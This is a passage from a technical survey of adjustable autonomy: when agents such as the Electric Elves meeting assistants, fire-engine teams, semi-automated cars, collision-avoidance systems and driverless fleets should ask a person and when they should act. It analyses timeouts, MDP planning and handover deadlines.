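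This arrangement works only if the second user answers. When Friday had learned to ask and got no answer, it waited indefinitely while the other participants wasted their time in the meeting room. The developers therefore added a five-minute timeout, after which Friday took the action that the first tree recommended. When a user like the second one in the trial did not reply, Friday now relied on a tree that the user had refused to trust.

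With the timeout in place, the system went into continuous use and made four serious errors, which Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe list. Those affected included Pynadath and Tambe.

| Error | Role of the learned rule | Role of the timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director | Caused the error by over-generalising from its training examples | None reported |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | Recommended the wrong action | Caused the error by forcing Pynadath's agent to choose |
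| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | Caused the error by ignoring the accumulated nuisance | None reported |
| Volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give | Over-generalised from a few examples | Put the bad rule into effect when he didn't reply |

A longer timeout would not have prevented the first or third error. The agent that kept delaying the meeting applied its rule correctly every time, but the rule did not account for earlier delays. Each five-minute delay may have been reasonable on its own, but together they came to about four hours.

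The other two errors happened only because the user did not reply and the recommendation was bad. Chalupsky and colleagues say that Friday tried to ask Tambe about the presentation, but had to follow its faulty rule when he did not reply within the five minutes.

Five minutes was a particularly poor timeout for that question. Scerri and colleagues later assumed average reply times of five minutes at a workstation, an hour by handheld, and two days for a request to present. If the reply rate is constant, 63%, 8% and 0.2% of those replies, respectively, arrive within five minutes. An agent that asked about a presentation was therefore almost certain to decide for itself.

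The fallback was also the same however serious a mistake would be. Scerri and colleagues calculate that asking, waiting five minutes and then acting does well when the agent's decision is about as good as the user's, but badly when the user's decision is worth ten times as much, a ratio they consider realistic for important meetings.

### The replacement

The second version used an MDP for each meeting. Its state records who controls the decision, whether the user has replied, where she is, whether the meeting is still pending, and both its original and current start times relative to the clock. With time divided into very small steps, this comes to 2,800 states per meeting. (In one of their experiments, Scerri and colleagues give the figure as 2,760.)

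In each state, Friday can ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by one of several lengths, cancel it, or announce that the user will or won't attend. Asking and waiting each take one time step. If the user replies during that step, her decision is final. If she doesn't, she still has control, and the MDP moves to a later state where Friday chooses again from the same options. In the first version, when the user didn't reply, Friday either did nothing or, after five minutes, followed the tree's recommendation.

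Postponing the meeting takes no time in the model. Time is measured relative to the meeting's start, so a postponement sets the clock back, and the user keeps control if she already had it. The MDP also includes the probability that she will move during each step, for example from her office to the meeting room. Her location affects how soon she is likely to reply and how late she is likely to be, so Friday can change its plan as she moves.

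The reward for a state and action is, in simplified form,

value of the user's reply − rescheduling penalty − waiting penalty + value of the meeting − penalty for asking.

Each term represents a different consequence:

- The rescheduling penalty depends on the number of people attending, the length of the delay and how soon the meeting was due to start. It becomes infinite at the fourth postponement, so Friday can never postpone a meeting more than three times.
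- The waiting penalty depends on how late the user is likely to arrive after the announced start.
- The value of the meeting has one part that counts if the meeting takes place and another that counts only if the user attends.
- The penalty for asking depends on the device. A message to a mobile phone carries a larger penalty than a dialog box.

Friday finds its policy by value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values stop changing. In an example from Chalupsky and colleagues, the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the meeting, so Friday asks her what to do. If she still isn't there when the meeting is due to start, it waits. Five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without her permission. The postponement gives her more time to reply or arrive, so Friday doesn't yet have to risk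 cancelling the meeting or announcing her absence.

As a simplification, the model treats users' replies as accurate. If a user answers "delay by 15 minutes", it assumes that she will be there 15 minutes later. It doesn't allow for her being too optimistic, so it overvalues asking users who regularly underestimate how late they will be. In the general form of the MDP, a reply also ends the process, so there is no state for a user who has promised to come at 3:15 and isn't there.

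### What users could forbid

The reward function contained the designers' estimates of how well each user decides and how quickly she replies. Users often knew more about this than the designers, but few could have expressed what they knew as transition probabilities. They could instead enter the prohibitions described in the previous section by picking the features of a situation on a form. They could also require a situation or action, and the agent then had to plan so that it was certain to occur.

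Some users forbade their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others specified situations in which the agent could only ask the user what to do. A user might do this for meetings that start while she is in her office, because she knows she will always answer there. In another example, the user forbids the agent from acting on its own five minutes before a meeting if it has already told the others whether she is coming.

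A rule that allows Friday only to ask the user brings back part of the original problem. While the rule applies, Friday can't postpone the meeting or announce anything, however long the user stays silent. This does little harm if the rule covers only a few minutes and she does answer from her office. But if she applied it to every state, Friday would wait forever whenever she didn't reply.

Scerri and colleagues collected ten constraints from all their users and applied them together to one meeting's MDP. The constraints removed 1,180 of the MDP's 2,760 states, cut the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5, and reduced the time to compute a policy by 28%. No single user was willing or able to supply all ten, and even the full set left Friday with a great many possible strategies, so the constraints could not have replaced the planner.

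### Why waiting forever scores so badly

To check the MDP's choices, Scerri and colleagues used the formulas from the previous section to calculate the expected utility of four simple strategies in six situations. They assumed the user stayed where she was. Here are two of the six situations. D means postponing the meeting.

| Situation | A | H | HA | HDA | Strategy the MDP followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
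| Small meeting, user in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |

In the first situation, asking with a timeout is worth almost three times as much as deciding immediately, and postponing adds very little. In the second, the user takes about an hour to reply while a large group waits. The best timeout is then so short that asking gains nothing over acting alone, and postponing makes things worse.

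The losses under H become enormous when the wait cost grows faster than the chance that the user still hasn't replied shrinks. The cost grows as ωe^(ωt) and the chance shrinks as e^(−ρt), so the expected wait cost from replies around time t is proportional to e^((ω−ρ)t). If ω is less than ρ, the total stays modest. If ω is greater than ρ, late replies dominate the average, however unlikely they are, and the total is finite only because the cost stops growing at the deadline.

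Suppose ω is 0.1 per minute. A user at her workstation replies in five minutes on average, so ρ is 0.2 and the expected wait cost is 0.2 points. A user on her Palm takes an hour on average, so ρ is about 0.017. Her expected wait cost is about 2,600 points if the cost stops growing after two hours, and about 58 million if it stops after four.

A figure like −2 × 10¹⁷ depends mostly on when the curve is assumed to stop. Colleagues in a meeting room would leave long before they had lost that much. Scerri and colleagues don't report the growth rates behind their table, so a reader can't recalculate its entries. The conclusion that Friday shouldn't wait forever is still sound, since the first version had already shown what happens when it does, but the numbers don't measure how much better the alternatives were.

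Scerri and colleagues report that the MDP's strategies matched the best ones in their table almost exactly, if the initial postponements are ignored. That exception is large, because in four of the six situations the MDP postponed the meeting twice before it asked the user anything. They explain that postponing gave Friday time to find out where the user was going, which has no value in formulas that assume she stays put. But in the first row of the table, the strategy includes three postponements of a small meeting, the most that the reward function allows, and the other participants might have preferred that Friday ask the user sooner.

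### When the agent asks more and when it asks less

Scerri and colleagues then varied the weights in the reward function and counted the states in which Friday would ask the user under each resulting policy. They expected Friday to act alone more often as the harm from delay grew, and the results partly matched this expectation.

They first varied the penalty for rescheduling. When it is low, Friday asks the user in few states, because wrongly postponing a meeting does little harm and Friday can decide alone. Friday also asks in few states when the penalty is very high, because it is confident that it shouldn't postpone the meeting and instead announces that the user isn't coming. It asks most at intermediate values, where the right choice is uncertain and the user's knowledge would settle it.

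The same peak appeared when they varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, but the drop at the high end had a different cause. When the penalty was high, Friday was less likely to consult its user because a slow reply was too great a risk, even though these were the cases where its own decision was most likely to be wrong. At very high values, a third postponement also became worthwhile, despite the large penalty.

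Friday also asks in fewer states as the expected reply time grows. Over most of the range, a longer reply time makes little difference, but within a narrow band the agent almost entirely stops asking. This band lies at longer reply times when the penalty for asking is smaller. Scerri and colleagues attribute the sudden change to the gap in quality between Friday's decisions and the user's, which often falls within a small range, so the growing penalty for waiting outweighs the benefit of asking in many states at about the same point.

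An error in the estimated reply time therefore matters a great deal inside that band but little far from it. The deployed weights lay in flat regions, where small changes hardly altered the policy. The policy was most sensitive to the value of a meeting held without the user, but the deployed value also lay in a flat region.

These counts show in how many states a policy has Friday ask the user, not how often people received questions. A policy that asks in 500 states may interrupt people less than one that asks in a handful, if the 500 seldom occur and the handful occur every day. The experiments show how the planner responds to its inputs, but estimating how often Friday would interrupt a user would require weighting each state by how often it occurs for that user.

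### Seven months of use

Ten users in the research group relied heavily on the system between June and December 2000. Their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays without being told to.

Chalupsky and colleagues give different totals. Of 1,128 meetings monitored, 285 were rescheduled, 230 of them automatically and 55 by hand. That is about a quarter of all meetings, compared with half in the other paper. Neither paper explains the difference, but they may count meetings differently or cover different periods. In both sets of figures, the agents often acted alone and people still stepped in regularly.

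The agents also ran auctions for the presentation slots. Each Friday agent bid on its user's behalf, stating whether she was able and willing to present, and an auctioneer agent decided when to stop waiting for more bids. Some people never bid, which is another form of non-response. One auction closed with four bids from nine possible bidders. Chalupsky and colleagues list eight auctions. The system chose the presenter in six, and people chose in the other two, in unusual circumstances such as a visitor's arrival. One winner's bid described him as willing but not capable, which both papers present as a sign of flexibility.

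The agents turned out not to need an MDP to decide when to close an auction. Because the meetings were alike and bids arrived in a fairly regular pattern, one strategy was always best, and it could be written in three lines of code. When Scerri and colleagues replayed three auctions from their logs, the three-line version closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% of the available time remaining, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the MDP. In a four-day auction, the largest of these differences would be about six hours.

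The records of these auctions contain small errors that don't affect the conclusions. Scerri and colleagues' results table dates the auctions to 2001, but their table comparing the two versions dates three of them, with the same numbers of bids, to 2000, which fits the period of use. The results table also omits the eighth auction, held in November, and lists two auctions on August 3, where Chalupsky and colleagues list one on August 3 and one on August 31.

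After the MDP replaced the decision trees, the agents never repeated any of the four serious errors. Their remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Scerri and colleagues credit the planner. A wrong cancellation now carries a large penalty, so Friday asks before it cancels. Friday can also postpone a meeting to give a silent user more time, and one long delay scores better than many short ones.

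This before-and-after comparison had no group of users who kept the old version. Scerri and colleagues also don't say how many meetings the decision trees had handled when they made their errors, so the earlier error rate is unknown. If errors were independent and somebody noticed every one, no errors in 700 meetings would still be compatible with a true rate of about one in 230. The agent that volunteered Tambe had even fewer chances to do it again, because the eight auctions received only 55 bids.

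The improvement also can't be due entirely to looking ahead. The designers wrote the limit of three postponements into the reward function, and the same limit would have stopped the old version's fifty delays. They could also have barred the decision trees from cancelling meetings without permission. A fair test would have compared the MDP with decision trees that had these safeguards.

The users were members of the research group, and some had designed the agents. They knew what a question from Friday meant and what would happen if they ignored it, so they may have answered more readily than other office workers would. They also had good reason to put up with its mistakes. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that subjective feedback made it hard to say whether the agents' decisions were optimal, and they report no survey of the users.

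There is better evidence that people found the system useful in daily work. Group members sent each other very few e-mails about late arrivals, because the agents passed on the news. They objected more to the loss of privacy, since Friday posted their locations on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective, again lists privacy among the project's main lessons, along with adjustable autonomy and social norms.

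Some users also began to arrive a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. The group may have welcomed this, but the agents had changed the punctuality they were predicting. Lateness estimates from the first weeks would later have been too high for these users, and an agent that kept using those estimates would have asked and postponed more often than necessary.

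## Handing over control with seconds to spare: emergency teams, aircraft and cars

Friday could wait minutes for an answer and postpone the meeting if none came. A car nearing a closed road or an aircraft on a collision course has only seconds, and nobody can postpone the deadline. A person may start to respond but not finish in time. The agent's fallback also takes time, so an agent that waits until the deadline will be too late to use it.

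The last safe moment for agents to take back control is the deadline minus the time their fallback takes. Suppose a fire will spread in 20 seconds, and the agents controlling the fire engines need 4 seconds to divide the engines among the fires without human input. They must take back control within 16 seconds. If the fallback sometimes takes longer, they should subtract close to its longest duration rather than its average.

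Now suppose the agents have asked the incident commander to decide. She started studying the map at second 10, and her order takes effect as soon as she gives it. Her decision time is normally distributed, with a mean of 8 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. At second 16 she is still thinking. She has a 98% chance of finishing before the fire spreads, but the agents give up their fallback if they let her continue.

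The agents' best choice depends on how bad it would be to miss the deadline. If her decision is worth 10 points, theirs 6 and no decision 0, letting her finish is worth 9.8 points on average, so they should wait. If missing the deadline instead loses 1,000 points, letting her finish is worth −13.5, and they should take the decision back even though she is almost certainly about to answer.

### Fire engines and a commander who may be wrong

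In *RIAACT* (2008), Schurr, Marecki and Tambe studied this kind of team in DEFACTO, a disaster simulator. A human incident commander and six fire-engine agents must divide the engines among several fires before the flames reach neighbouring buildings. The commander sees the whole city but not what each engine faces, so she can give an order that an agent at the fire has reason to think is bad. In earlier trials with the simulator, following human advice had sometimes made the team do worse.

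Their model of transferring control therefore also covers disagreement. A decision by the human or the agents is "inconsistent" if the other side objects to it and "consistent" otherwise. The team can carry out an inconsistent decision anyway, or first try to resolve the disagreement. The team earns a reward only if it finishes before the deadline.

All these actions take an uncertain amount of time, which causes trouble for an ordinary MDP that divides time into steps. If a deadline is 8.7 seconds away and the planner uses five-second steps, it can consider acting now or in five seconds and nothing in between. With steps of a tenth of a second, it needs 87 copies of every state. Schurr and colleagues instead use a time-dependent MDP, which keeps a small number of states and gives each one a value that varies continuously with time. If Δ is the deadline, the value of being in state s at time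 t is

V(s, t) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) ∫₀^(Δ−t) d(τ)[R(s, a, s′, t + τ) + V(s′, t + τ)] dτ.

Here P is the probability that action a leads to state s′, d(τ) is the probability density that the action takes time τ, and R is the reward. The integral stops at the deadline, so an action that finishes too late contributes nothing. The solution gives the best action for each state and amount of time left.

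In a first test, the human took 3 seconds on average to decide, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and the agents took half a second. Resolving a disagreement took 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Schurr and colleagues measured rewards in buildings saved, out of a maximum of ten. The best policy had these switching points:

| Situation | Best action with more time left | Switching point before the deadline | Best action with less time left |
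|---|---|---|---|
| Agents hold the decision | Hand it to the human | 3.9 s | Decide themselves |
| Human holds the decision | Let her decide | 3.6 s | Take it back |
| Agents have decided, human disagrees | Try to resolve the disagreement | 14.8 s | Carry out the decision |

The last switching point comes so early because resolving the disagreement gains little. An agent decision saves six buildings if the human agrees and five if she doesn't, so trying to resolve the disagreement is worthwhile only if there is more than a five-in-six chance of finishing in time. With the durations above, that requires about 14 seconds to remain, including half a second to carry out the decision.

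The 2008 paper lists a reward of 6 for a human decision if the agents agree and 7.5 if they don't. This is probably a mistake, since resolving a disagreement with the human would then lose buildings. The 2009 version gives a reward of 10 for a decision that both sides accept.

Schurr and colleagues then tested the policy in DEFACTO with a simulated commander. In every run, she had already given an order that the agents considered bad, and the fires would spread in 8.7 seconds. The agents either always accepted the order, always rejected it, or followed the RIAACT policy, which could also try to resolve the disagreement. Schurr and colleagues assumed that half of the disagreements were useful to raise, and they averaged the results of 50 runs for each setting.

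The RIAACT policy saved more buildings than either fixed rule, and its advantage shrank as resolving took longer. The reason is visible in the chance that an attempt ends within 8.7 seconds, which follows from the durations they used:

| Average time to resolve | Standard deviation | Chance of finishing within 8.7 s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1 s | almost 100% |
| 6 s | 4 s | 75% |
| 9 s | 5 s | 48% |
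| 12 s | 6 s | 29% |
| 12 s | 2 s | 5% |

They report a small but statistically significant advantage even in the last setting. This is hard to explain, because if an attempt almost never finishes in time, the best policy should carry out one of the two decisions at once, as the fixed rules do.

In the 2008 model, an attempt to resolve a disagreement runs until it succeeds or the deadline passes. The 2009 version lets the agents stop the attempt at any moment, which can completely change the best policy. Suppose the commander's disputed order would save 7.5 buildings, an agreed decision would save 10, and either takes exactly half a second to carry out. With 8.7 seconds left, the agents must start carrying out a decision within 8.2 seconds. An attempt to reach agreement that takes 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5, has a 44% chance of finishing in that time.

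If the agents can't break off the attempt, it is worth 0.44 × 10, or 4.4 buildings, so they should carry out the order immediately, which is worth 7.5. If they can break off the attempt at 8.2 seconds and carry out the original order, the attempt is worth 0.44 × 10 + 0.56 × 7.5, or 8.6 buildings. An attempt with a secure fallback can't do worse than acting at once, unless the delay or the argument does harm.

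These experiments show how the planner behaves when its assumptions are true. The simulated commander always answers, and she almost never takes more than 6 seconds, because her response times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1. A real commander might be on the radio to someone else and miss the deadline. The model could allow for this by giving some of her decisions a response time longer than the deadline, and the agents would then take the decision back earlier.

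### Plans that allow for a failed handover

A fire-engine agent can always take back the decision and make it itself, but a self-driving car may be unable to do so if it is about to enter a road it can't drive on. In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016) plan for this case by treating the handover as an action that can fail.

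In their model, the state records both where the car is and who is driving. Each action also has two parts, a direction to take and the driver wanted for the next stretch of road. If the car intends to keep driving, the next state depends only on how it moves. If it asks the human to take over, the probability of the next state is

T(s, a, s′) × ρ(a′),

where T is the probability that the current driver gets the car from s to s′ by taking direction a, and ρ(a′) is the probability that a′ is driving afterwards. The car keeps moving while it asks. If it asks on the last stretch of road it can handle and the handover succeeds 80% of the time, there is a 20% chance that it ends up driving on a road it can't handle.

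Wray and colleagues adapt Zilberstein's idea of a live state, which here means a state in which whoever has control can act. A strong plan always stays in live states, which is a stricter requirement than making the bad outcome unlikely. Zilberstein proposes that a planner should first ensure that the plan stays in live states and only then look for the most efficient way to the goal, much as the office assistants checked users' prohibitions before comparing expected utilities.

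A separate POMDP handles the handover. Its hidden state includes the driver's condition, about which the car's sensors give noisy evidence. At each step, the car chooses whether to send a message and which one, or to abort by pulling over to the side of the road. The choice takes into account the time left and how annoying repeated messages are. Solving this POMDP gives the route planner the success probability ρ, so the planner doesn't have to model individual messages.

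The risk of a failed handover can change which route is best. Suppose a 30-minute route includes a stretch that only the human can drive, and a 40-minute route has none. Handovers succeed 80% of the time, and when one fails, the car pulls over and loses 20 minutes before the driver is ready. The shorter route then takes 34 minutes on average and is the better choice unless the success rate falls below 50%. But if there is nowhere to pull over, a failed handover leads to a dead end, and a strong plan must use the longer route even if handovers succeed 99% of the time.

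The guarantee depends on two assumptions that Wray and colleagues make. The first is that the car can always abort a handover safely, which may not be true in a tunnel or beside roadworks. The second is that the human can drive in every state, so a state with a sleeping driver in control would count as live. Their paper defines the model and shows a driving simulator but reports no test results.

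### Pilots who may not follow an advisory

Collision avoidance in aircraft is harder still, because the system has no fallback of its own. All large transport aircraft carry TCAS, which warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. If the pilots don't respond, TCAS can strengthen or reverse the advice, but it can't fly the manoeuvre, so it has to give its advice early enough for slow pilots to act on it.

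*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) models the pilot's delay as random. Each second after the first advisory, a pilot who hasn't responded has a 1/6 chance of starting to respond. The average delay is five seconds, but 16% of pilots have not responded after ten one-second steps, since (5/6)^10 = 0.16.

The spread matters even in a simplified encounter, where two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and one must climb 100 feet above the other. In Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's model, a pilot who responds accelerates upwards at a quarter of the force of gravity until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. Gaining 100 feet this way takes about 5.6 seconds. A system that assumed a fixed five-second delay could therefore wait to alert the pilot until 10.6 seconds before the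 aircraft would meet.

| Advisory issued before the aircraft meet | Time the pilot has to respond | Chance that a pilot with a random delay responds too late |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6 s | 5 s | 40% |
| 15.6 s | 10 s | 16% |
| 20.6 s | 15 s | 6% |
| 25.6 s | 20 s | 3% |

A system that always alerted very early would issue mostly unnecessary alerts. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer assign a penalty of 1 to a near-collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The penalty is 0.01 for a first advisory, 0.009 for strengthening it and 0.01 for reversing it. An advisory on its own is therefore worth issuing only if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than about one percentage point. They solve the resulting MDP in advance and store the results in lookup tables for use in flight.

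The system can't directly measure whether the pilot is responding, so it estimates this from the aircraft's vertical speed. In one simulated encounter, it advised a descent after 19 seconds, when descending had the lowest expected cost (0.044, compared with 0.046 for giving no advice yet and 0.055 for climbing). When the aircraft hadn't started to descend two seconds later, the system strengthened its advice. The pilot responded three seconds after that, and the aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS gave its first advice six seconds later than the new system, and a near-collision followed.

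They also had to model what a pilot does when the advice changes. In the simpler of their two models, he has a 1/4 chance each second of starting to follow the new advice, and until then he follows none. In the other, a pilot who is already descending may keep descending after the advice changes to a climb. A system built on this second model has to reverse its advice in more situations, because the pilot needs longer to reverse the manoeuvre.

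Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer compared the designs by simulating half a million encounters, based on nine months of radar data, with three kinds of pilot. The table gives near-collisions per 100,000 encounters.

| System | Pilots with a fixed delay | Random delay, pilots drop old advice | Random delay, pilots may keep following old advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for a fixed delay | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
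| Optimised for pilots who drop old advice | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Optimised for pilots who may keep following it | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 |

When all pilots took the expected time to respond, the system designed for a fixed delay did no better than the first system designed for random delays. The standard errors averaged about 10% of the estimates, so a difference of 0.1 is not meaningful. When response times varied, the fixed-delay system had up to about twice as many near-collisions. Planning for random delays therefore had a large benefit when response times varied, and little or no disadvantage when they didn't. It led to slightly more alerts, in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%, compared with 47.5% for TCAS.

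Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested each system against pilot models of their own. Every modelled pilot has the same 1/6 chance of responding at each step, so all of them eventually respond. If 20% of pilots never responded and the rest behaved as modelled, 33% would have done nothing after ten steps, rather than 16%. A pilot who was still silent by then would have a 61% chance of never responding, so stronger advice might achieve little.

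The chance that a pilot will respond may also depend on the encounter. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, warn that simulations which treat all encounters alike can underestimate the collision risk in encounters where pilots are unlikely to respond.

Research on this method led to ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to succeed TCAS. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) again name pilot variability as one reason such systems are difficult to design. However, Stroeve (2023) writes in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* that studies validating TCAS and ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, have mainly used deterministic simulations. He compares their results with those of simulations in which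 sensor errors and pilot responses vary.

### Takeover requests in cars

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can stop. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) bases its rules for automated lane keeping on that fallback. It covers cars that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver may do something else but has to take over when the car signals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the original text, in force from January 2021, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the amendments of January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

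Under the 2023 text, a takeover request (officially a "transition demand") proceeds as follows:

| Time since the request began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, switches off films and other entertainment on its screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, adds vibration if the car is moving, and keeps this up until the request ends |
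| 10 s at the earliest | Begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver hasn't taken over |
| Until the car stands still | Slows down with its hazard lights on, while the driver can still take over |

The minimum-risk manoeuvre has to end in the safest stopping place the car can reach. This could be the hard shoulder or, if the car can't change lanes, its own lane. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², and after it has stopped, it must not move again until the driver acts.

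The driver gets at least ten seconds. The regulation sets no maximum, so the manufacturer can let the car wait longer if there is enough distance. A minimum makes sense because a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard, and a car that stopped too soon would create that hazard even though its driver was about to respond.

For an event that the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the regulation contains the last safe moment almost word for word. The car must make its request early enough that, if the driver never responds, the minimum-risk manoeuvre will bring it to a standstill before the event. Braking also delays the car's arrival, so the limit is easier to calculate in metres. With speed v in metres per second, ten seconds of waiting and steady braking at 4 m/s² take

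10v + v²/8 metres.

At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres while it waits and 163 metres while it brakes, so it must request a handover at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, 201 metres are enough. These figures assume that the car doesn't slow down while it waits and can stop in its own lane.

The car has to prompt the driver to take over as soon as it detects an unexpected problem, such as a missing lane marking or a load that has fallen off a lorry. After a severe failure, it may begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake hard or swerve by itself rather than rely on the driver to take over, and it may delay giving up control until the danger has passed.

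The regulation also requires the car to check beforehand whether the driver could respond. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must request a takeover. It must also monitor signs such as blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the controls. If fewer than two of these signs have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning. If the driver doesn't react suitably within 15 seconds of the warning starting, the car must request a takeover.

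Under these limits, if a driver loses consciousness just after giving the last sign of being available, the car may take 30 seconds to notice, warn for another 15 and then wait at least 10 before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, it travels almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The car is still driving itself and watching for obstacles during this time, so the delay matters most if something happens that it can't handle.

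The timings may have changed since 2023. The Council of the EU listed No. 157 among the regulations that the UN's vehicle forum might modify in June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems at the same session. The new regulation requires manufacturers to make a documented case that their systems are safe. European Union rules exempt fully automated vehicles from monitoring driver availability because they have no driver.

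The problem remains where a person still serves as the fallback. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, comments on the new rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. It asks regulators to make the role of this "fallback user" clear and not to underestimate how demanding it is.

### Why a quick takeover can be a poor one

A driver can grab the steering wheel within two seconds without understanding what is happening on the road. Zilberstein cites a 2013 study by Muttart and Fisher, which found that drivers don't slow down enough for a curve unless they scan it about five to eight seconds before reaching it. If a car requests a takeover six seconds before a curve and the driver responds in two, only four seconds are left. This takeover counts as a success if response time is the only measure, but the driver will probably enter the curve too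 fast.

In the terms of Scerri and colleagues' model, the driver's decision quality rises with the time she has spent looking at the road. How long she needs depends on what she was doing before the handover and how tired she is. Dense traffic or a pedestrian about to step out from behind a parked car makes a mistake just after the handover more dangerous. If she would have too little time, it may be better for the car to stop than to give her control.

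Under the UN regulation, holding the steering wheel during a takeover request isn't enough to switch the system off. The car must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that her gaze is mainly on the road or that she is looking in the mirrors. She can still override the system by steering firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating while she holds the wheel. The car may weaken or block her input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

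These checks detect where the driver is looking, which is easier to measure than what she has understood. A driver who only looks up at the ninth second passes as easily as one who has watched the road for all nine.

Average takeover times are also a poor guide to safety because they don't show how much drivers vary. Suppose two groups have log-normally distributed takeover times with a mean of four seconds, but the standard deviation is one second in the first group and four in the second. Fewer than one driver in 10,000 in the first group would need more than ten seconds, compared with about one in 15 in the second. A car designed around the average would treat the groups alike, but if it allowed ten seconds for a takeover, it would have to carry out its fallback hundreds of times as often for the second group.

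The two problems add up. If drivers start looking at the road with the same 1/6 chance per second as the pilots, and then need six seconds to understand the situation, only 52% are ready to drive ten seconds after the request. These are the drivers who started looking within the first four seconds. Another 32% are looking at the road but don't yet understand the situation. If the car waits 15 seconds, 81% are ready, but at 130 km/h it has to ask 181 metres earlier.

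## Several agents waiting for one person

Waymo's driverless taxis send their questions to remote staff shared by the whole fleet, so their requests compete for attention, unlike those of a car that asks its own driver to take over. Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 staff are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 cars. The cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

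This can happen even if the staff are as attentive as before. Suppose one person takes a minute on average to answer a question, does nothing else, and takes questions in the order they arrive. If questions arrive at random and her answer times follow an exponential distribution, the average time from question to answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of questions she can answer per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour. With 30 questions an hour, agents wait an average of two minutes; with 50, six minutes; and with 57, 20 minutes. At 60 or more, the queue keeps growing.

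Her response time therefore varies, and an agent cannot learn it once and rely on it. An agent that learned it on a quiet day would take a 20-minute silence to mean that she will never reply. If it then sent the question again, it would lengthen the queue.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so they can make more decisions on their own. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Outsiders can't calculate how close such a fleet normally runs to its limit. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often remote staff step in.

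### Searching while a question is pending

Wang and colleagues study agents that all put their questions to one person, such as a procurement manager. Each agent handles one task, such as a purchase, and lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, whether or not it has a question pending, an agent can search old records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. In each period, the manager is available with probability a and answers at most one question. A central controller decides what every agent does and which question she answers.

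The controller tries to minimise the total points lost. It loses w points per period for each unfinished task, where w is the task's delay weight, and c points for each search. It also loses κ points for each question, because the question interrupts the manager, and η points for each answer, because answering takes the manager's time. If an agent finds the information before the manager answers, it withdraws its question, which saves the η points but not the κ points.

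The records contain the information with probability p, and if they do, each search finds it with probability α. Every failure makes it more likely that the information isn't there. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

Suppose an agent has no other work left, its question is pending, and the manager is unavailable. It should search again if

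q(k)(η + w/a) > c.

A successful search saves the answer cost, η, and an average wait of 1/a periods, at w points per period. In Wang and colleagues' example, w and η are 1, a is 0.5, c is 0.1, p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, so a success saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3 points.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Expected saving from searching again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 |
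| 2 | 14% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 7.9% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.07 |

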